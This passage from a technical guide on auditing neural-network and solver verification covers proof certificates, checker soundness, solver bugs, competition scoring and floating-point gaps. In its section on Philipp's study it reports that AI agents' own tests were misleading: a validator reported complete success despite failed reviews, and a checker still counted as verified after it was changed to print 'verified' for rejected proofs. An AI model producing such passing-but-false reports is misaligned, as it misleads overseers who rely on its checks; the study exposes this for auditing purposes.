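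A negative multiplier is more dangerous because it can seem to prove a false verdict. If the verdict were "y ≤ 0.9", the rearranged query for the same case would be −2·x1 < −1.9. An issuer might take the true constraint −x1 ≤ 0, multiply it by −2 and write 2·x1 ≤ 0. Adding this to the query gives the contradiction 0 < −1.9, so the verdict appears to be proved. But multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses its direction, so the correct result is 2·x1 ≥ 0, which does not contradict the query. The checker prevents this error by requiring every multiplier to be non-negative.

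A certificate can also omit a case even if every multiplier in it is correct. If the issuer deletes the first row of the table, the other three rows still pass, but they don't cover an input such as x1 = 0.8, x2 = 0.4. The checker must therefore check the tree of cases as well as its leaves. At each split, it confirms that one branch has the unit active and the other has it inactive, and that the unit belongs to the network in the query.

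### How Marabou writes a proof tree

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added certificates to Marabou. Marabou describes a network as a set of linear equations, a range for each variable and a list of ReLU constraints. It first leaves out the ReLU constraints and searches for a solution to the rest with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems. If none exists, the query has no solution either. If simplex finds a solution that breaks a ReLU constraint, Marabou may split the query on that ReLU and try each branch separately, and the proof tree records these splits.

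Simplex works by adding multiples of equations together. When it finds that a branch is impossible, it has derived an equation that no values within the variables' ranges can satisfy. Marabou records the multiple of each original equation used to derive it, and these multiples form the certificate for the leaf. The checker adds the equations together using the same multiples and computes the largest value the total can take within the ranges. The total must equal zero, so if that value is below zero, the branch is impossible.

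In the running example with both units active, the combined equation is 2·x1 − 1 − y = 0. The ranges that Isac and colleagues use include their endpoints, so they can't express "y > 1". The range "y ≥ 1" can't be ruled out because x1 = 1, x2 = 0 satisfies it. An issuer might use y ≥ 1.001 instead. The left side is then at most 2 − 1 − 1.001 = −0.001, so it can't equal 0 and the checker accepts. But this certificate proves only that y is below 1.001, and the auditor should report that limit instead of 1.

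Marabou also tightens the bounds on a variable whenever it can, often thousands of times in one run. Storing a separate proof for each tightening would take too much space, so Marabou keeps only two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Some tightenings depend on how a ReLU behaves, not just on the linear equations. For example, when h1 is inactive, y equals h2, so the interval bound h2 ≤ 1 proves the verdict without another split. That bound holds because x1 + x2 − 1 is at most 1, and a ReLU never turns a number that is at most 1 into one above 1. The certificate records each such step as a lemma and names the rule that justifies it, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

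To check a proof, the checker:

1. confirms that the query at the root of the tree is the query it was given
2. confirms that each split covers both states of a ReLU unit in the query, and updates the ranges for each branch
3. confirms that each lemma follows from a permitted rule
4. adds up the equations at each leaf and confirms the contradiction

Isac and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Marabou found no violation in 113 of 180 queries. The proofs for those 113 had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query on average. Writing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time, and checking them usually took less time than solving the queries.

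The checker rejected 77 leaves across 16 queries. One bad leaf invalidates a query's whole proof, so about 14% of the queries had no complete proof. Isac and colleagues suspect rounding errors. They ran cvc5, a solver that uses more reliable arithmetic, on each of the 77 leaves. It confirmed that none had a solution, taking under 20 seconds per leaf. An auditor can repair a proof in the same way without repeating the whole search, but then has to either add cvc5 to the trusted base or have it produce certificates too.

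### A checker with its own soundness proof

Isac and colleagues wrote their checker in C++ using floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors of its own. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language and proof assistant. The new checker calculates exactly, and its soundness proof applies to the same code that the auditor runs.

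The theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree, the query has no solution. The proof starts at the leaves, where it uses half of Farkas's lemma: a valid list of multipliers rules out any solution. The other half, which guarantees that such a list exists, isn't necessary here. For each split, Desmartin and colleagues prove that any solution to the parent problem must also solve one of its two branches. So if neither branch has a solution, the parent has none, and the same reasoning applies at each split up to the root.

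The design also prevents gaps between cases. A split in an Imandra proof tree always has two branches, so an issuer can't leave one out. When Marabou splits the range of a single variable, the certificate supplies one number and the checker calculates the ranges on either side, so an issuer can't cover x1 up to 0.4 and from 0.6 upward but omit the values between. The team's 2024 preprint, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, left a proof of the whole implementation for later, so an auditor should use the newer version.

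Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two groups of queries.

| Network | ReLU units | Proofs checked | Marabou's average time | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts collisions between two vehicles | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Steers a robot | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. The Imandra checker took more than four times as long as Marabou itself, so re-running the solver on these queries would have been faster. Desmartin and colleagues think that exact arithmetic and simple data structures explain most of the difference, and that better data structures could make the checker much faster. An auditor could use the C++ checker first to find bad certificates quickly, then run the Imandra checker on those that pass.

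Desmartin and colleagues left 50 of the 506 proofs out of the test because they were 5 MB or larger. They also switched off the lemmas about ReLU behaviour, which Marabou relies on to handle larger problems, because they hadn't yet proved that part of the checker sound.

Some real controllers are about as small as these networks, but a network that recognises objects in images may have thousands or millions of units. The method is even further from working on large language models, partly because they contain smooth functions such as softmax. Marabou approximates smooth functions and, according to Desmartin and colleagues, doesn't produce proofs for those steps.

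### Verifiers that give only an answer

In 2022, Isac and colleagues knew of no neural network verifier besides their own that produced certificates. There seems to be no public list of which leading verifiers produce them in 2026, so an auditor has to ask whether the exact version and settings the issuer used do so.

Most verifiers construct some kind of evidence while they run, and *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) groups them by what they construct. Some calculate a bound in a single pass. Others divide the inputs into regions and bound the output in each, or show that no combination of active and inactive units is consistent with a violation. Another group carries an approximate description of all possible values forward through the network.

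A developer could turn much of this evidence into certificates. If a verifier divides the inputs into regions, the checker would confirm that the regions cover the whole range and that each bound is correct. Multipliers can prove a bound as well as a contradiction. In the running example, doubling x1 ≤ 1 proves that 2·x1 − 1 is at most 1. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* proposes a common format for both kinds of proof that doesn't depend on any particular solver. But the auditor has nothing to check if the verifier discards its evidence and outputs only "verified".

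The auditor can then give the query to a verifier that issues certificates, but such a verifier may be too slow for a large network. Otherwise, the auditor can run a second verifier and report that the result depends on trusting it. That is better than repeating the issuer's run, but it justifies less confidence than a checked proof.

### Proof logging for constraint solvers

Constraint solvers handle problems such as rostering and scheduling, where whole-number variables must satisfy many kinds of rules. Their answers are often claims like "no roster meets these rules" or "no schedule is cheaper", which need certificates for the same reason that "no counterexample exists" does.

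Gocht and colleagues' solver translates every rule into inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, and the auditor has to trust that translation. Flippo, Sidorov and colleagues avoid the translation in *Formally Verified Certification of Constraint Programming Proofs* (2026). Their checker reads the problem in FlatZinc, a standard format for constraint solvers, and handles several kinds of rule directly.

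One of their examples has three variables. x can be 0, 1 or 2, and y and z can each be 0 or 1. The rules are 5x + 4y ≤ 6 and x + y + z ≥ 3. The proof that no solution exists goes roughly as follows:

1. 5x + 4y ≤ 6 means that x is at most 1, and that if x is 1, then y is 0.
2. If x and z are at most 1, the other rule requires y to be at least 1. This contradicts y = 0, so x can't be 1 and must be 0.
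3. If x is 0, then y + z must be at least 3, but it can't exceed 2.

Each inference in the certificate is an "if … then" statement labelled with the rule that justifies it, so the checker never has to search for one. The hints in LRAT work similarly.

Writing out every step during the search would slow the solver down, so it records only the main conclusions. A second program then removes the conclusions that the final answer doesn't need and fills in the steps for the rest. This second program took about as long to run as the solver.

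Flippo and colleagues tried 161 problems from a 2025 solver competition, with a limit of 20 minutes each. They obtained complete proofs for 27 problems, which had a median of about 65,000 variables, and the checker accepted all 27 proofs. For 19 problems, checking was clearly faster than producing the proof. It took about as long for seven and ten times as long for one.

The checker has about 8,700 lines of Rocq code, compared with 63,000 for the solver and the program that completes its proofs. Rocq has verified the checker against a specification of about 200 lines, which the auditor can read in full. The auditor also has to trust Rocq, the OCaml compiler and the machine. Competition problems are written in MiniZinc and translated into FlatZinc, a lower-level language, but the proofs don't cover that translation. If the client wrote the rules in MiniZinc, the auditor has to examine the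 translation separately.

A certificate can also be valid but prove less than the issuer claims. If someone stops the solver after it proves that every schedule costs at least 4, but before it proves that the minimum is 5, the solver can still issue a valid certificate for the lower bound of 4. The auditor should therefore read the conclusion the checker accepted, as well as confirming that the certificate is valid.

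### When proofs grow too large

Each extra ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so 32 units allow about four billion combinations and 137 allow more than 10⁴¹. Solvers avoid checking nearly all of these by ruling out many at once, but they can't always do so.

A ReLU network with no violating input may not always have a reasonably short proof of that fact. Checking whether a network has a violating input is *NP-complete*, which means that any violation can be confirmed quickly, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. Isac and colleagues point out that if the absence of a violation always had a reasonably short proof, this would settle whether the classes NP and coNP are equal, a major open problem in computer science.

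Gocht and colleagues measured how much time and storage long proofs can take. On four standard benchmarks, writing the log made their solver 8.4 to 61.1 times slower and produced files of 12 to 104 GB. One benchmark, a problem of assigning facilities to locations, took the solver 5.6 seconds without logging and 149.5 seconds with it. Checking the 19 GB log then took about 65 hours. These figures are close to a worst case, because the solver wrote its logs in a readable but inefficient format and the benchmarks use simple rules that it normally processes very quickly.

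The way a solver writes its proof can greatly affect the proof's size and how long it takes to check. In a benchmark about placing 88 queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, Gocht and colleagues found that justifying each inference separately would have produced a 1.1 TB proof and taken an estimated 138 days to check. Adding general statements that the checker could reuse reduced this to about 100 GB and less than a day. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* applies a similar idea to neural networks, combining certified bounds from two branches into one statement about their parent that the solver can use elsewhere.

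Once the checker has confirmed the splits at the top of a tree, an auditor can also have different machines check the branches below, because no branch depends on another. Checking only a sample of the leaves is inadequate. If an issuer has planted one false leaf among 13,000, a random sample of 1% has a 99% chance of missing it.

### Tying the certificate to the query

A certificate proves something only about the query that the checker receives. Suppose the inputs of the running example can reach 1.2, but the issuer's query caps them at 1. The certificate passes with the issuer's query. With the correct query, the case where both units are active ends in 0 < 0.4, which is not a contradiction, so the checker rejects the certificate. The auditor should generate the query from the deployed weights and the specification, then give the checker that query with the issuer's certificate.

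The auditor's version of the query has to match the issuer's closely. A list of multipliers usually refers to constraints by position, so if the auditor's software puts x2 ≤ 1 before x1 ≤ 1, the checker may apply the multiplier 2 to the wrong constraint and reject a good certificate. The issuer can prevent this by supplying the program that generates the query or by putting the constraints in a standard order. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* describes a method for ordering them. The weights must also match exactly. If the issuer's software rounded them to six decimal places when it wrote the query, the proof is about a slightly different network.

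Solvers also simplify a query before searching. Marabou's certificates didn't cover this stage in the experiments by Isac and colleagues. If the simplification wrongly recorded that h2 is at most 0, the solver would correctly prove a limit for h1 alone, and the certificate would pass. Ranges that come from interval bounds are easy to recalculate, so the auditor should do that instead of accepting the issuer's figures. When simplification alone settles a query, as it did for some that Desmartin and colleagues ran, Marabou issues no certificate. The auditor should count such answers as unchecked, even if the issuer's summary lists them with the certified ones.

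One verdict may also need several queries. Isac and colleagues focus on queries whose conditions must all hold at once. To prove that y stays between 0 and 1 with such queries, an issuer has to run one for y above 1 and another for y below 0. The auditor should work out which queries the verdict needs before opening the issuer's files, because a valid certificate for one query doesn't show that another is missing.

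## Tests of solvers and checkers: how often they are wrong

Researchers keep finding errors in solvers and checkers. Bjørner and colleagues call it the field's "dirty little secret" that even the best solvers sometimes return "solutions" that break the constraints, or report that no solution exists when one does. An auditor may have to rely on a solver because no certificate is available, or on a checker that nobody has proved sound. The confidence such a tool deserves depends on how it has been tested.

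### Fuzzing and differential testing

*Fuzzing* tests a program on random inputs, as the Csmith project did with C compilers. A solver's inputs are formulas, which the fuzzer generates from scratch or by altering existing ones. Wrong answers are harder to notice than crashes, because nobody knows the right answer to a random formula. *Differential testing* therefore gives the same formula to two solvers. If one reports a solution and the other reports that none exists, at least one of them is wrong.

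Suppose a fuzzer changes the running example's query from y > 1 to y ≥ 1. One solver returns x1 = 1, x2 = 0, and the other reports no solution. Substituting the values gives y = 1, so the second solver is wrong. A false "no solution" is the dangerous error for an audit because it can hide a counterexample. *Once4All* (2025), which describes a fuzzer for SMT solvers, counts any disagreement over whether a solution exists as a soundness bug.

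Differential testing misses a mistake when both solvers make the same one. If the solver writes certificates, a checker can replace the second solver. Bjørner and colleagues point out that the tester then doesn't need to know the right answer, and that the check exposes faulty reasoning even when the answer is correct.

Fuzzers have found many bugs in tools that people use to prove things:

- The solver z3, which many program verifiers depend on, has a record of dozens of soundness bugs, according to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*.
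- In a six-month campaign, *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) reported 135 bugs in solvers, compilers, a database and other software. Developers have confirmed 107 of them. Twenty reports concerned cvc5, the solver that Isac and colleagues used to re-check the leaves that Marabou's checker had rejected. Only some of the 135 are soundness bugs. One of these is in z3 and involves a formula that mixes whole-number arithmetic with cosines.
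- Fuzzing led to fifty fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). It also exposed several soundness bugs in commercial programs that compare a chip design with a C program. Chip makers trust these programs enough to approve designs on the strength of their answers.

Given these counts, an auditor should expect even a well-maintained large solver to contain some soundness bugs. The counts are not error rates, because fuzzers produce strange formulas that few real queries resemble, and the number of bugs found depends partly on how long people looked. The auditor can look up the issuer's exact version in the bug reports and check whether the query uses an affected feature.

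### Software verifiers in competition

Competitions come closer to measuring error rates, because every tool runs on the same tasks. The main track of the SAT Competition requires a proof with each "no solution" answer, usually in the DRAT format. Verifiers for whole programs have no proof format as simple to check.

SV-COMP is the largest contest for software verifiers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes 36,402 tasks on C programs and 1,731 on Java programs, each with an expected answer. A verifier answers True if the program has the stated property and False if it doesn't, and in many categories it must also supply a *witness*. A witness for True can be a statement that holds every time the program reaches a certain loop, while a witness for False describes how the program goes wrong. A program called a *validator*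 then tries to confirm the witness.

A validator often has to search for the missing parts of the argument, so it is more like a second verifier than a small proof checker. Several validators, including CPAchecker and UAutomizer, are also verifiers. In 2026 the organisers cut the time for confirming a True answer from 15 minutes to five, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task.

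The table gives results for some of the medal winners. A task counts as solved if the answer was correct and, where the rules required confirmation, a validator confirmed it.

| Verifier | Tasks | Solved | Correct but unconfirmed | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAutomizer | All C | 16,550 | 736 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | All C | 21,632 | 930 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | All C | 16,158 | 347 | 2 | 3 |
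| ESBMC-kind | C, unreachable code | 7,273 | 2,456 | 0 | 0 |
| iekke | C, concurrent programs | 2,473 | 216 | 44 | 22 |
| JBMC | Java | 1,033 | 315 | 1 | 13 |

The three overall winners for C gave fewer than one wrong answer in a thousand, and validators failed to confirm 2% to 4% of their answers. ESBMC-kind made no mistakes in its category, yet validators failed to confirm a quarter of its answers. A missing confirmation is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

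The low error rates probably understate what an auditor would see. The tasks are public, and teams can submit their tools repeatedly, inspect the results and fix bugs before the final run. An issuer's program has not gone through this process. The table also lists only medal winners, and some other tools did far worse.

The rules also let a verifier score points for True without a confirmed witness for concurrent programs and for Java, because the formats and validators aren't ready. The same applies to memory safety and to many C programs that use arrays or floating-point numbers. All 35 wrong proofs by iekke and JBMC fall in these categories, so a user who didn't already know the right answers would have had no required evidence to check.

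The scoring also allows more risk than an audit should. A correct True answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so a team gains points on average by letting its tool answer True whenever the chance of error is below 1 in 17.

Validators make mistakes too. Among witnesses for True answers, UAutomizer judged 74,061 correctly and confirmed 11 bad ones. CPAchecker judged 73,398 correctly, confirmed two bad ones and rejected 16 good ones. For most witnesses, the organisers don't know the right judgement, so they go by a vote in which at least two validators must give a result and at least 75% of those results must agree. If enough validators share a mistake, the organisers count it as correct. Beyer and Strejček accept that these error counts may not be completely objective.

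### Neural network verifiers in competition

VNN-COMP is the equivalent contest for neural networks. It relies even more on one tool's results to reveal another's mistakes, because for most tasks the right answer isn't known beforehand. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and gives the scoring rules. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores nothing.

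A tool that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. A tool that reports "the property holds" supplies no evidence. If two tools disagree, the one reporting the violation has the burden of proof. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same rule for the previous year. The rule is fair to the tools, but a false "holds" is penalised only if a rival finds a counterexample.

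In 2023 the verification tool Marabou reported that every property held in a set of tasks on vision transformers, a type of network that processes images. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that these results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. Comparing Marabou with the other participating tools could not have revealed this, because none of them had found a counterexample in any of the tasks.

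For 2026 the organisers tightened the test for counterexamples. Earlier contests accepted inputs that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance. In the running example, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give exactly y = 1, which just satisfies "y ≤ 1". With a tolerance, one tool could correctly prove the limit, another could submit this input as a violation, and both would count as right. The input must now lie exactly within the stated range. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that proved the property. An auditor should be at least this strict before calling a verdict refuted.

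The organisers have also replaced the query format. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no well-defined syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers in several programming languages. All the main benchmarks now come in the new format, although tools used the old one when they couldn't read something. An auditor who runs two verifiers on one file should therefore check which version each used.

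### Networks with planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues build networks with known violations of a property, so they can test a verifier without comparing it to another tool. If the verifier reports that the property holds for one of these networks, it must be wrong.

The violations have to be hard to find. Verifiers usually begin with a quick *adversarial attack*, a search for a nearby input that the network misclassifies, and begin the expensive proof only if the attack fails. A violation that the attack could find would never test the code that constructs proofs. Zhou and colleagues hide their counterexamples as follows:

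1. They take an input with a known label, choose a random point within the permitted distance of it, and assign that point a random wrong label.
2. They train the network to give the planted point its wrong label, but only narrowly. The training penalty is max(0, s − w + λ), where s is the network's score for the correct label, w is its score for the wrong one and λ is a chosen margin. The penalty reaches zero once w exceeds s by λ, so training has no reason to widen the gap. A wider gap would make the point easier to find.
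3. At the same time, they train the network to resist attacks on all the inputs. This tends to undo the planted mistake, so they train on several recent attacks at once to keep the process stable.
4. They discard the input if a stronger attack finds a counterexample, or if the planted point ended up with the correct label.

This produced 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues also included ordinary inputs so that developers can't assume every property is false. The tests exposed soundness bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. Some of the people who built the benchmark also develop α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026. The correct answers to most problems in that contest are unknown, so a solver can win despite having soundness bugs.

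Auditors can test a solver by planting counterexamples in small variants of the system under audit. Suppose the issuer's solver has the bug from the previous section and skips the case where both units of the running example are active. The auditor could change the second line to h2 = max(0, x1 + 0.8·x2 − 0.9). At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, this gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.1, so y = 1.1. The output exceeds the limit of 1 only where both units are active, so the faulty solver would report that the limit holds, and the auditor would know that the solver is wrong.

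The earlier altered program, with h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5), would be a poor test for this bug because its output reaches 1.5 at x1 = x2 = 1, where h1 is 0. A solver that skipped the other case could still find a violation there. A planted counterexample reveals only bugs that affect the part of the search where it lies. A verifier that passes all 206 tests may still be unsound, and a verifier that times out on every task also passes.

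### Unstable solvers and timeouts

Solvers can also fail by timing out. An SMT solver uses rules of thumb to guide its search, so a small difference early on can lead to a very different search. Renaming a variable, reordering the constraints or upgrading the solver can turn a quick proof into a timeout, even though the query means the same thing. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* cites a 2023 study, *Mariposa*, as evidence that edits that preserve a query's meaning can change the solver's response.

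These tools also fail to answer far more often than they answer wrongly. CPAchecker won SV-COMP's largest C category with 8,053 of 14,375 tasks solved and two wrong answers. It gave no usable answer on about 41% of the tasks, after up to 15 minutes of processor time on each.

**A timeout leaves the verdict "not reproduced".** The auditor's report should state the time limit, the machine and the solver version. Before giving up, it is worth trying the issuer's exact version and settings, then a few copies of the query with variables renamed or constraints reordered. If one copy succeeds, timeouts on the others don't count against that result, but a counterexample from any copy does once the auditor has confirmed it on the deployed program.

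When a proof fails after a solver upgrade, the new version may have searched in an unlucky order. Or its developers may have fixed a soundness bug that the original "proof" depended on, in which case going back to the old version would reproduce a false answer. Philipp's tests of z3, for example, used builds from before and after its developers fixed soundness bugs in its reasoning about finite sets. An auditor can distinguish the two explanations by checking a certificate, but not by running more copies of the query on the old version.

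Certificates also avoid most of the instability, because an auditor who has the original query and certificate does not need to run the solver again.

### Philipp's checkers and the bugs they exposed

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (November 2026), by Tobias Philipp of the German company secunet, tests checkers as well as solvers. Philipp had AI agents, mostly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, write certificate checkers and proofs that the checkers are sound. A human set the goals and reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the code or the proofs.

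For most certificate formats, the agents produced two checkers. They generated one from definitions they had proved sound in Isabelle. They wrote the other in Rust, for speed, and verified it with Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs. The format for fixed-width binary numbers and floating point has only the Isabelle checker.

Verus relies on z3, so the fast checkers would have depended on a solver they were meant to make unnecessary. The agents therefore extended z3 to write certificates and checked every answer that Verus used for 20 Rust packages, including the three fast checkers. All 3,726 queries passed. Both checkers accepted 3,710, and the Isabelle checker accepted the other 16. The process took about as long as Verus's own run. In a separate test on answer-set programs, a kind of logic program used for planning and configuration, both checkers accepted 15,662 of 15,693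 results.

Philipp then compared other tools against the verified checkers, cvc5 and exhaustive search, and found defects in three proof checkers and five solvers.

| Tool | Kind | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| lrat-check | Proof checker | Accepts a final contradiction that has no justification |
| lrat-trim 0.2.0 | Proof checker | Accepts a justification based on a clause that is always true, such as "x or not x" |
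| drat-trim | Proof checker | Reads a number with a leading zero in base 8 |
| z3 | Solver | Reports no solution to some solvable problems, including one about finite sets |
| clasp | Solver | Reports no solution to a program that has two, and can report a wrong optimum |
| Boolector 3.2.4, Bitwuzla 0.9.1 | Solvers | Misread some local definitions and then report no solution to a solvable problem |
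| Sundance | Solver | Ignores commands that withdraw an assumption |

The lrat-check defect is easy to reproduce. The formula has two clauses, "x1 or x2" and "not x1 or x2", and setting x2 to true satisfies both. The false proof is a single line that declares a contradiction and lists no earlier clauses as hints. A correct checker rejects this proof because nothing leads to a contradiction, but lrat-check reports it as verified. A bad hint should only cause a rejection, but this holds only if the checker applies its own rule.

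The fault in drat-trim is in how it reads the file. Philipp's formula requires x8 to be true and x10 to be false, which is possible. He wrote the second requirement as −010. The checker read this as −8, so it treated the formula as requiring x8 to be both true and false, and accepted the proof.

Sundance misread an input file and produced a valid proof for a different problem. The file temporarily assumes x = 1, withdraws that assumption, then assumes x = 2 and requests a check for a solution. The solution is x = 2, but Sundance ignored the withdrawal, combined the two assumptions and reported no solution. Its proof that x can't be both 1 and 2 is valid, and Philipp's own verified checker accepted it because the checker received the problem as Sundance had interpreted it. A checker that reads the original file avoids this error only if it handles every command in the file.

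Philipp reported most of these defects to the tools' maintainers on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed both faults he reported, and z3's maintainers had closed three reports, two of them with a fix. The maintainer of lrat-trim confirmed the fault in the released version. These findings are the best-supported part of the study because anyone can run Philipp's short examples.

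The study also found that the agents' own tests could be very misleading. Philipp wanted to confirm that each query sent to z3 preserved the meaning intended in Verus, so the agents wrote a formal description of Verus's intermediate language and an automatic validator based on it. The description failed four of its six reviews, although the validator reported complete success in every round. One reviewer found that two programs split a specially constructed name into words differently, so a false query passed both the validator and the certificate check.

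In another case, reviewers inserted 18 mistakes into a parser, and the agents' tests missed 15, including three that could have let a false claim through. An early version of a verified checker still counted as verified after it was changed to print "verified" for every proof it rejected, because its soundness proof didn't cover the printed message. Philipp extended the proof to cover the choice of message. When he later attacked the whole system, the verified checkers withstood the attacks, but he found six gaps in the surrounding process tools.

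All 3,726 queries passed, but about 95% of them came from the three checkers and the rest from small example programs, nine of which were from an earlier tutorial by Philipp. The agents designed the certificate format for this code, so the result doesn't predict how much of another company's code would pass. Philipp is the study's only author, and the AI reviewers came from one model family.

The certificates don't cover the first steps of Verus's translation either. Philipp knows of three bugs there that let an ordinary program "prove" a false statement. In each case, Verus mistranslates the query, and the certificate is valid for the mistranslated query. The Isabelle checkers don't depend on Verus, which is one reason for having both.

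### When two tools share their mistakes

Running a second solver helps only if it is unlikely to fail on the same input as the first. Suppose each of two solvers gives a false "no solution" on one query in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about one query in a million. If a tenth of each solver's errors have a shared cause, both are wrong on about one query in ten thousand, a hundred times as often.

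The solvers Boolector and Bitwuzla have two developers in common, and both solvers processed local definitions incorrectly in a similar way. An auditor who used one to check the other's answer could have got the same wrong answer from both and missed the error.

Verification tools often share components. Beyer and Strejček list 20 solver libraries and frameworks that at least two SV-COMP tools use, including z3 and Boolector. In VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use Gurobi for some of their work, so a bug in Gurobi could affect both verifiers even if they were developed separately. NNV and n2v come from the same university, and so do nnenum and Vibecheck. The new VNN-LIB parsers make tools less likely to read a file differently from one another but more likely to misread it in the same way.

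Teams that share no code can still make the same mistake, because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Philipp cites this experiment when he warns that AI agents working in separate sessions are not independent reviewers. He suggests using a second model family for one member of each pair.

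Philipp's two checkers are therefore only partly independent. They use different programming languages, compilers and proof tools, so one compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. But they follow the same specification, and the agents who wrote the Rust version read the Isabelle one. If the specification permits an invalid step, both checkers will accept it.

An auditor can apply the same test to any two tools by listing what they share: the specification, the input parser, outside libraries, the compiler, the developers and the AI model that wrote the code, if one did. When the tools agree, that is evidence only about the parts they don't share, so everything on the list stays in the trusted base. Rail assessors use separately developed tool chains for the same reason.

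Using independent checkers protects better against accidental errors than against a dishonest issuer. Two checkers with unrelated bugs will rarely both fail on an honestly produced certificate, but someone who knows the bugs may be able to construct a certificate that exploits both, as Kumar showed with two of Lean's kernels. If the issuer has a strong reason to cheat, the auditor should choose at least one checker without telling the issuer which.

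## The running system: arithmetic, hardware and replay of single decisions

The certificates for the running example use exact fractions, but a deployed program normally uses *floating-point numbers*, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits. A sound checker can therefore accept a correct certificate for a limit that the program exceeds. In the last step of an audit, the auditor looks for such mismatches, partly by replaying logged decisions.

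### Precision and the order of operations

Neural network libraries typically use *single precision*, which keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives a result halfway between the two, which the standard rule rounds down to 2²⁴. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0 in single precision. In *double precision*, which keeps 53 binary digits, it is 1.

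The order of addition also matters. If a single-precision program computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 instead, the large numbers cancel first and the answer is 1. Each unit in a large network may add up thousands of products, and the software orders these additions for speed.

The running example has no margin for rounding when x1 = 1. Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and rounds halves upward. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0.005, it computes h1 = 0.995. The sum x1 + x2 is 1.005, which it rounds to 1.01, so h2 = 0.01. Then y = 0.995 + 0.01 = 1.005, which it also rounds to 1.01. This output exceeds the limit, although the proof about real numbers is correct.

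Ordinary single precision stays within the limit if the program follows the formulas as written. The sum h1 + h2 can exceed 1 by at most half the gap to the next representable number, and the standard rounding rule rounds such a sum back to 1. But showing this requires a separate argument, which fails if the processor is set to round upward.

The original proof that y ≤ 1 in exact arithmetic covers rounding only if the required limit is higher than 1. In single precision, rounding can add at most about 0.0000002 to y, so the proof would be enough if the requirement were y ≤ 1.000001.

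### Proofs that don't cover the machine

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding can make a verifier's answer wrong in practice. Jia and Rinard darkened an image until it only just passed MIPVerify, a verifier that checks whether any small change could alter the label a network gives an image. They then made tiny random changes, of about two ten-millionths of the brightness scale, near the point where the network was least certain. Some of these changes altered the label when the network ran in PyTorch, a widely used library. PyTorch has several ways of computing the same layer, and each rounds differently, so they had to search for such changes separately for each one.

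A verifier usually has to prove that f(x) ≥ 0 for every input x in a range, where f is the network as a mathematical function (1 − y in the running example). *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the problem that a verifier ought to solve instead, the *deployed verification problem*, which replaces f(x) with the set of all outputs the machine could give for x. This set depends on the environment, meaning the precision, the hardware, the software and every order of operations that might occur. The verifier has to prove that no output in the set is below zero.

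Many verifiers guard against rounding error by rounding each interval's lower bound down and its upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting interval always contains the exact answer. It also contains the machine's answer if the machine always uses one order of operations and the verifier follows it. But if the machine may use any order, there are always inputs and orders that produce an output outside the verifier's interval.

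In the earlier sum, for example, a verifier that cancels the two large numbers first gets an interval containing only 1. A single-precision machine that adds the 1 first outputs 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier used the machine's order, it would get the interval from 0 to 2.

A verifier could use the order of operations that gives the most extreme result, but Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find it. They suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general. They also built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or order of the arithmetic, and each of the eight verifiers they tested wrongly certified some of these networks. The tests show what a dishonest issuer could do, but don't measure how often rounding invalidates a proof about an honestly trained network.

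The mismatch between real-number and floating-point arithmetic can also produce false alarms. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that a counterexample found with the former may not be a counterexample for the floating-point program, and that this has happened on competition benchmarks. This is one reason to confirm every counterexample on the deployed program.

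### Remedies and their costs

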